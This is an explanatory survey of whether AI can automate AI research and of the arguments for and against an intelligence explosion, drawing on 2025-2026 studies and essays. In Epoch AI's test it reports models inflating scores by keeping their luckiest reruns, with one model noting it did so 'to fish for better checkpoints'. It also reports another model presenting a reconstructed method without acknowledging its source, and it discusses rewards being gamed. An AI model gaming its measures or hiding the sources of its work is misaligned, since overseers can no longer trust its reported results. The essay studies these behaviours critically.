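Later systems have had similar successes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that wrote code for one step of AlphaFold and beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The specialists who set the task observed that its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed. The essay contrasts this with Muon, a method for computing training updates that people invented in 2024 while competing to train a small language model quickly. Muon cut training time by 21%, a gain of similar size, but it was a new method, while the AlphaFold code improved on a known one.

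AI also helps people with this kind of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. It randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6.

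### A learning rule found by machine

While AlphaEvolve edits programs that people can read, DiscoRL, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2025, learns the learning rule itself. AlphaZero turns games into updates using a formula that people wrote, but DiscoRL uses a second neural network, the meta-network, to produce updates. The meta-network receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces the targets that the agent should move towards.

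Training has two levels. At the first, agents play games and update themselves using the meta-network's targets. At the second, the system calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the rewards the agents earned after updating, then adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have raised those rewards. Some of the agents' predictions have no predefined meaning, so the meta-network can determine what is useful to predict.

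The team trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed every human-designed learning rule, including MuZero's. They then tested it in environments not used to discover it. New agents still had to practice in each environment, but they used Disco57 to learn from that practice. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, they beat all published methods. On NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, they would have placed third among more than 40 teams in a 2021 competition, without the game-specific help that the leading entries used.

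DiscoRL is the closest AI research has come to AlphaGo Zero, because it used no human text and no demonstrations of how to design a learning rule. It was also efficient, since the team reports that the best rule emerged after about as much play as three ordinary training runs on each game. One reason is that DiscoRL calculates which way to adjust the meta-network, whereas a researcher whose new formula scores lower has to guess what to change.

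People still decided that a better learning rule for games was worth finding, and they supplied the games, the scores and the design of the meta-network. The choice of games mattered, because a rule discovered in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent runs it and reports back. There are eight tasks, such as selecting training text for a language model, and each attempt may use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and budget but no AI help in designing experiments.

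They compare how much computing each side needs. If the best expert attempt takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

Every task came with a score the model could check throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model could not see the score or learn how it was calculated. On these versions, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could also see the score as they worked, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

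The submissions were competent but not original. A language model sorted 540 of them by how much they departed from published work, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, which suggests that little gets invented in forty hours on one chip.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

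Models are getting better at predicting results before anyone runs the experiment, which would make trials cheaper. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last one) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A model that can predict results this way contains a rough simulator of AI research, learned partly from other people's experiments.

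### Matching a human invention

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something of value. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new way of training language models. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method.

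OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods it knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have held it back.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest one. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will typically score almost two points above average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its own record as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it was not simply confused about statistics. A measured score is therefore a weaker check than the proof checker Lean, which rejects a false proof no matter how many times it is submitted.

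Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only obstacle.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no score to optimize. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central question from each of two unpublished papers. For each question, it had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

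The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' opening ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never returned to them. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

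Each agent could ask other AI systems to review its drafts, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use them as judge models to train better researchers. This study can't show whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

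Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team also discloses that some of its leaders already doubted that runaway self-improvement was near. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, so they don't seem specific to one model.

METR's results from November 2026 show a similar division. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities public models would need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models are still better at coding than at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical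 arguments less well than people did.

### Can anyone mark a good question?

Experts disagree with each other, which makes it hard to train this kind of judgement on their opinions. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers judged which of each pair was better. At first, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their scores and set aside the judgements they were unsure of, the team estimated that a researcher would match the remaining labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 matched 60%, which is only about two standard errors better than guessing with 92 pairs.

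A model trained on researchers' judgments of proposals would learn which proposals researchers like, but some important ideas looked unpromising to most researchers at first. The reward could instead depend on which questions prove fruitful, but it would then arrive years later and depend on what everyone else did in the meantime.

The weakness also appears outside AI research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

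### Why the results differ

A model can choose experiments twice as efficiently as the best experts, yet similar models can't produce a publishable paper. This is partly because the standards of comparison differ. TasteVal's experts had 40 hours of computing and invented nothing new. Epoch AI compared its models with a published invention, one of the few ideas that worked out of the many that researchers tried. Most human researchers would also fail to match it if given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to invent something.

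The tests also gave the agents different amounts of guidance. TasteVal supplied a problem and a score, and Epoch AI supplied a goal and a strong existing method to beat. Kirgis and colleagues supplied only a question, so the agents had to decide what would count as an answer, which was what they did worst.

Progress between models also explains some of the gap. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, has a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, well below Opus 5.5's. A newer model might do better on the same questions. But METR's staff were judging recent models when they found none of the proposed tests useful, so the difference between scored and unscored work remains.

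AI with weak judgement can still speed up research, because people can supply the judgement. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

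A doubling is about what one would expect if AI had made half of the work much faster. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If half of a project's time goes into tasks that AI makes a hundred times faster, the project finishes only about twice as fast. METR did not derive its estimate this way, and the true share of such tasks is unknown. Kapoor and Narayanan do expect rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify, as in making AI systems cheaper to run.

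### What the models had read

All of these systems except DiscoRL relied on language models trained on human text, including published research and code. The TasteVal models could also search the internet. The better attempts mostly combined several published techniques that nobody had combined in exactly that way, as did 72% of the human submissions. The techniques in existing papers can be combined in far more ways than people have tried, so a model could keep finding improvements like these for a long time without new human writing.

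Experiments also give a model information that it could not get from reading. For example, it can train a small network on a new mixture of data and measure the error. Running out of data is therefore less of a threat to AI research than to pretraining. The more pressing limits are the cost of the experiments and the difficulty of knowing which ones are worth running.

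## Arguments about an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would follow if AI did the work of improving AI, because better systems would do better research and so produce still better systems. These systems would eventually surpass the people they had learned from and would need another way to keep learning. People on several sides of the argument cite AlphaZero as evidence on whether this is possible.

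### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2017

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge of particular fields and from specialised parts that many companies build and trade, and less from a system's overall design, or "architecture".

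In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's position. Go players had built up their knowledge over centuries, so a newcomer without it should have struggled. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. It also came from one laboratory, had a simple design and used no specialised parts from other companies. Go programs had never come close to beating a professional, but within two years they were far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky concluded that accumulated human knowledge is a weak barrier, and that abilities can jump even before AI starts improving itself.

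Yudkowsky conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play". Elsewhere, a learner needs facts that it can only get by observation, such as which counter has the red dot. But he argued that Hanson could use such facts to defend his position only if they were very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. The AI would also have to be bad at absorbing them from people, who learn them from each other all the time. Yudkowsky suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence that it was false.

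Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outdo everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He had never doubted that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most practical problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson thought progress across all fields had been so slow that human-level AI might be centuries away. He suggested that better evidence would come from seeing how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be.

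Much broader systems now exist, and they partly support both sides. A language model is one network with a fairly uniform design, yet it can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which favours Yudkowsky on architecture. But it learned by reading a large share of what people have written, which favours Hanson on accumulated knowledge. No single laboratory has moved far ahead of the others either, since Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

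Pretraining also settles the part of Yudkowsky's assumption that concerns recorded knowledge, because models absorb in months what people recorded over centuries. The part about facts that nobody has recorded yet is still disputed.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks AI should collect those facts itself. He made the case with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue roughly as follows:

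1. A system that only imitates people can become competent at many things but probably can't surpass them in most important ones.
2. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries aren't in that data.
4. A system that acts and observes the results creates new data, which improves as the system does.

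"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that AI will become superhuman mainly by learning from its own experience. One of its examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

The proposal depends on where the rewards come from. At present, an expert might read a cake recipe and judge it good without anyone baking the cake. Silver and Sutton say that a system trained on such "prejudgement" can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want "grounded" rewards that measure consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it. A language tutor's reward could be its student's exam results, and a health assistant's could combine heart rate, sleep and activity. A neural network would select which signals to combine for each user's goal, and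 would be corrected when the user was dissatisfied.

The first premise applies in fewer cases than it seems to. The original AlphaGo began with human games and still beat Lee Sedol, so starting from human data doesn't cap a system that then improves through practice. Human judgement also limits systems less than Silver and Sutton suggest, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced.

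Grounded rewards have their own weakness because a system can learn to improve the signal without achieving the goal it stands for. For example, some drugs lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. The user's feedback is supposed to catch this, but that again relies on a person noticing the mistake. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by trial and error, as they do when they set goals for each other, but acknowledge that this method offers no guarantee.

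The time it takes to get results is a harder problem. If a million people each baked one cake a week, a recipe assistant would collect as many results in five weeks as AlphaGo Zero did in its first run. But adding a million language students would not make their exam come any sooner, and a diet's effect on heart disease can take decades to appear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" from simulators to open-ended problems. They also say that waiting for real-world results, as in drug trials, may be "a natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. Their essay therefore supports the view that AI can surpass people without new human data, but gives less support to the idea that it will do so explosively.

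Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its picture of the world. If they are right, AI cannot do all its practising inside a data centre, because no simulation run there would be accurate enough.

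### Silver's company

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It calls the systems it wants to build "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes as Europe's largest seed round. Six people had joined as "cofounders" by September, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, also helped develop DiscoRL, the machine-discovered learning rule, and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable.

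According to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), Ineffable had no product in June, when it agreed to rent computing from Google. The September news was about staff, and the company declined to say more. So far, its existence shows only that investors will pay a great deal to find out whether Silver is right.

### Davidson on algorithms that transfer

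Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks AI could do the decisive learning in a data centre, whereas Sutton wants it to learn in the world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out Davidson's case. It responds to the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect.

1. Trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go.
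2. Learning algorithms transfer well. AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both games. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images and sound. The human brain evolved among hunters on the savanna and can learn string theory.
3. Once AI is superhuman at AI research, it will find a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.
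4. That algorithm will also work on real jobs.

AI could therefore learn most jobs quickly once the explosion had produced such an algorithm. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of that occupation within four months. Companies might refuse to share their data, since a rival could then use the resulting AI, but Davidson expects them to accept deals in which the AI they train works only for them. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion.

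AlphaZero is weaker support for the idea of an intelligence explosion than it seems. Chess, shogi and Go each have an exact simulator, a list of legal moves and an undisputed result, so AlphaZero shows that an algorithm can transfer between domains that share those features. In domains that lack one of them, such as Stratego, Diplomacy and language, researchers usually had to change the algorithm or add human data.

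AlphaZero also needed a very large number of games to learn, which was acceptable only because games are easy to simulate. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm that is both general and sample-efficient, and AlphaZero is general but not sample-efficient.

The transformer is a better example of transfer because it works on both text and images, which have little in common, though developers still had to supply huge amounts of each. The brain is the best example, since people learn new jobs from little data, but evolution shaped it in the real world. Davidson replies that evolution did not select brains for their ability to do physics, whereas AI companies can aim for transfer and measure it. They could develop algorithms on coding and mathematics, test them on accounting software, online games and a few physical jobs, and keep the ones that transfer best.

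DiscoRL offers some evidence about this strategy. Its learning rule transferred to unfamiliar games, though less well when the system had discovered the rule in very simple games. But all of these tasks were games with scores, so the results don't show whether an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work as well in a hospital.

### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson's second concern is what AI would learn from during the explosion. He defines the human-quality ceiling as roughly the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. Developers can improve data below the ceiling by filtering out bad text or by paying experts. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models. Experts can't supply data above the ceiling, so an AI has to construct better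 examples than any that exist, by thinking about each one for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers it can check.

Davidson expects the ceiling to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the ceiling makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

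The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it multiplies the length of the first step by c₁ and the second by c₂, progress accelerates only when

1 × c₂ < 4 × c₁

If the first step is slowed by a factor of 1.5 (c₁), the second would have to be slowed by a factor of 6 (c₂) to stop the acceleration. That margin is comfortable, but it depends on assuming that the second step would otherwise have been four times as fast as the first. If the steps would otherwise have taken four months and three months, slowing them by factors of 1.5 and 2 would make both take six months, which is enough to stop the acceleration.

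The handicap might grow as the work improves, because better work is harder to check. Davidson argues that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. That is true of proofs and most software, but less clear for research judgement, on which even experienced researchers often disagree.

He adds a further obstacle, the "paradigm tax". Models understand the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and a few papers by the inventor won't make up for that. The AI could therefore become worse at research by adopting its own inventions, until it generates enough practice material or learns to manage with less. Davidson would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

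Two of Davidson's concessions matter more than these delays. He says data shortages might significantly postpone the explosion, because models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. He also says some improvements to AI work best when developers increase computing and data too. An explosion inside a data centre would have a nearly fixed stock of chips, which he thinks "could very plausibly block" it. He classes this second problem as a shortage of computing, so it doesn't contradict his title, but it would still stop the explosion.

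### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, rejects the idea that an isolated AI could become good at everything. He starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most jobs, AI companies don't have the data that would let a model practise. Programming is the exception, because the code that people leave behind is the work itself. In other jobs, people mostly leave descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary.

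He argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a thousandfold improvement is useless when there is no relevant data. For example, he doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Reed thinks simulation wouldn't help either. An AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulated version is realistic. And some facts don't exist until people act, such as what customers will choose when they see a new product. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan loses nearly all its predictive value within about five minutes of play.

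Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only by working in them. He argues that an AI that improved itself against its own tests would get higher scores without becoming more useful. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the changes that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench coding test.

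The premise about practice is too strong. Absolute Zero got better at mathematics by practising coding, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in a negotiation game without training for it. Reading about a skill evidently helps a model more than Reed's comparison with chess commentary implies. Still, neither result shows a model becoming superhuman at something it had never practised.

People could also create the missing data, as Davidson proposes with his cameras. Reed told Transformer that this would be slow. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. He thinks such delays would add several years, while Davidson expects about one year for most work in competitive industries. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, so they disagree largely about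 speed.

Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, faces a similar limit when it builds training environments. Some of them teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. These tasks must be designed by people who specialize in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says there are only so many good specialists to hire. He thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods, and that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

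The obvious answer to this shortage is to have models write their own tasks. Explorer-Zero's self-set tasks worked nearly as well as human-written ones, but in simulated apps that people had built. To replace McIntyre's experts, a model would have to build a realistic environment for a skill it doesn't yet have.

### A game as good as Go

All the Go programs discovered new ways to play a game that people had invented. Demis Hassabis said in March 2026 that true invention would mean creating a game as good as Go.

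A computer could already do part of this. One program could propose rules, and another could learn each new game by self-play. The first could then keep the games that have short rules, give neither side a large advantage and let players keep improving for a long time. But a game might pass all these tests and still bore everyone who tried it. No program can measure in advance whether people will find a game worth playing for thousands of years, as they have with Go. This is a clear example of Reed's point that some signals come only from people.

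An AI that couldn't invent a game as good as Go might still be able to improve AI. A central question in Dwarkesh Patel's November argument is whether an intelligence explosion needs deep invention or just a lot of competent problem-solving.

### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Patel used to suspect that AI would need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every skill, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

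The year's mathematical proofs did much to persuade him, because they showed that AI can solve extremely hard problems if somebody states them precisely. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

He then argues that AI research needs the ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of proved conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas an AI company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because they already knew about attention, the method it uses to pass information between distant parts of a text. If the next big advance is also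 a combination of known ideas, a very persistent, widely read AI might find it.

Patel's remaining premise, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is that progress on a few measurable things will improve AI in general. He suggests measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A method that improves one of these should be useful elsewhere, just as the transformer, invented for translation, proved useful for other tasks. He imagines a single year bringing as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

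Patel also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show how much the companies rely on AI, but they don't measure how much faster it makes them.

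Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is defining a measure that a system can't game. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method supports her objection, since both models inflated their scores. Patel replies that pretraining tries to improve the prediction of unseen text, so in that case the measure is the same as the goal. His other measures are further from what a company would want to sell.

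Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel finds this encouraging because the improvements came mostly from filtering text and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But filtering only selects the best of what people have written, so it can't raise the data above Davidson's ceiling. If much of the past progress came from filtering, that source of progress will run out.

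Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that for several years AI could be vastly superhuman in mathematics and other formal subjects while doing worse than people in most office jobs. The essay allows that an intelligence explosion would change this. So the proofs alone can't settle the matter, and Patel's case depends on his claim that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which AI excels.

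### Erdil's longer forecast

Two weeks after his essay, Patel hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040.

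Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. For that to happen, each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find before the gains ran out. He thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely.

In an earlier discussion published by Epoch AI, Erdil said that his 2023 predictions about mathematics had been too pessimistic. His AGI forecast seems to have moved closer too, since the opening segment of a previous interview with Patel was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. All this is consistent with his doubts about an intelligence explosion, because none of it shows that the gains would continue without more chips.

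In the explosion Erdil describes, ten years of progress might take six months, which is twenty times the normal pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about twice the pace of a year before. Davidson's rough calculation gives a similar figure for the *start* of an explosion. He assumes that AI multiplies research labour by ten and that labour accounts for half of software progress, with computing supplying the rest. Software would then improve about three times as fast (√10), but AI overall only about twice as fast, because growth in computing would not speed up. A doubling could therefore be the start of an explosion or a useful gain that goes no further.

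The two forecasts are closer than they look. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A few more years of data on how fast AI companies improve their systems could easily provide that evidence, or instead lower Kokotajlo's estimate.

### What each side would have to give up

Each argument has a premise that it can't do without, and for each premise some observation would count heavily against it.

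| Who | Premise at risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A fast enough learner can quickly acquire the facts that people took centuries to gather | Very capable AI still has to wait for trials and surveys |
| Hanson | Broad ability takes many separately developed parts | One simply designed system learns most jobs without specialised additions |
| Silver and Sutton | Signals from the real world make good rewards | Systems trained on them mostly learn to game the signals |
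| Davidson | An efficient learning algorithm developed on digital tasks will work on the rest | The best algorithms need redesigning, or far more data, in each new field |
| Reed and McIntyre | A model needs field data or expert-built practice for each skill | A model becomes expert in an unfamiliar field with neither |
| Patel | Raising measurable scores is enough to automate AI research | Scores keep rising, but AI progress does not speed up |
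| Erdil | The gains from self-improvement soon run out if the stock of chips stays fixed | Progress becomes many times faster without a matching growth in chips |

Some of these premises could be false without ruling out an intelligence explosion. If Davidson is wrong about transfer, AI might still improve explosively at software, mathematics and AI research, while progress in medicine and politics would depend on gathering data. Reed could accept that outcome, because his essay is about what AI can learn outside the data centre.
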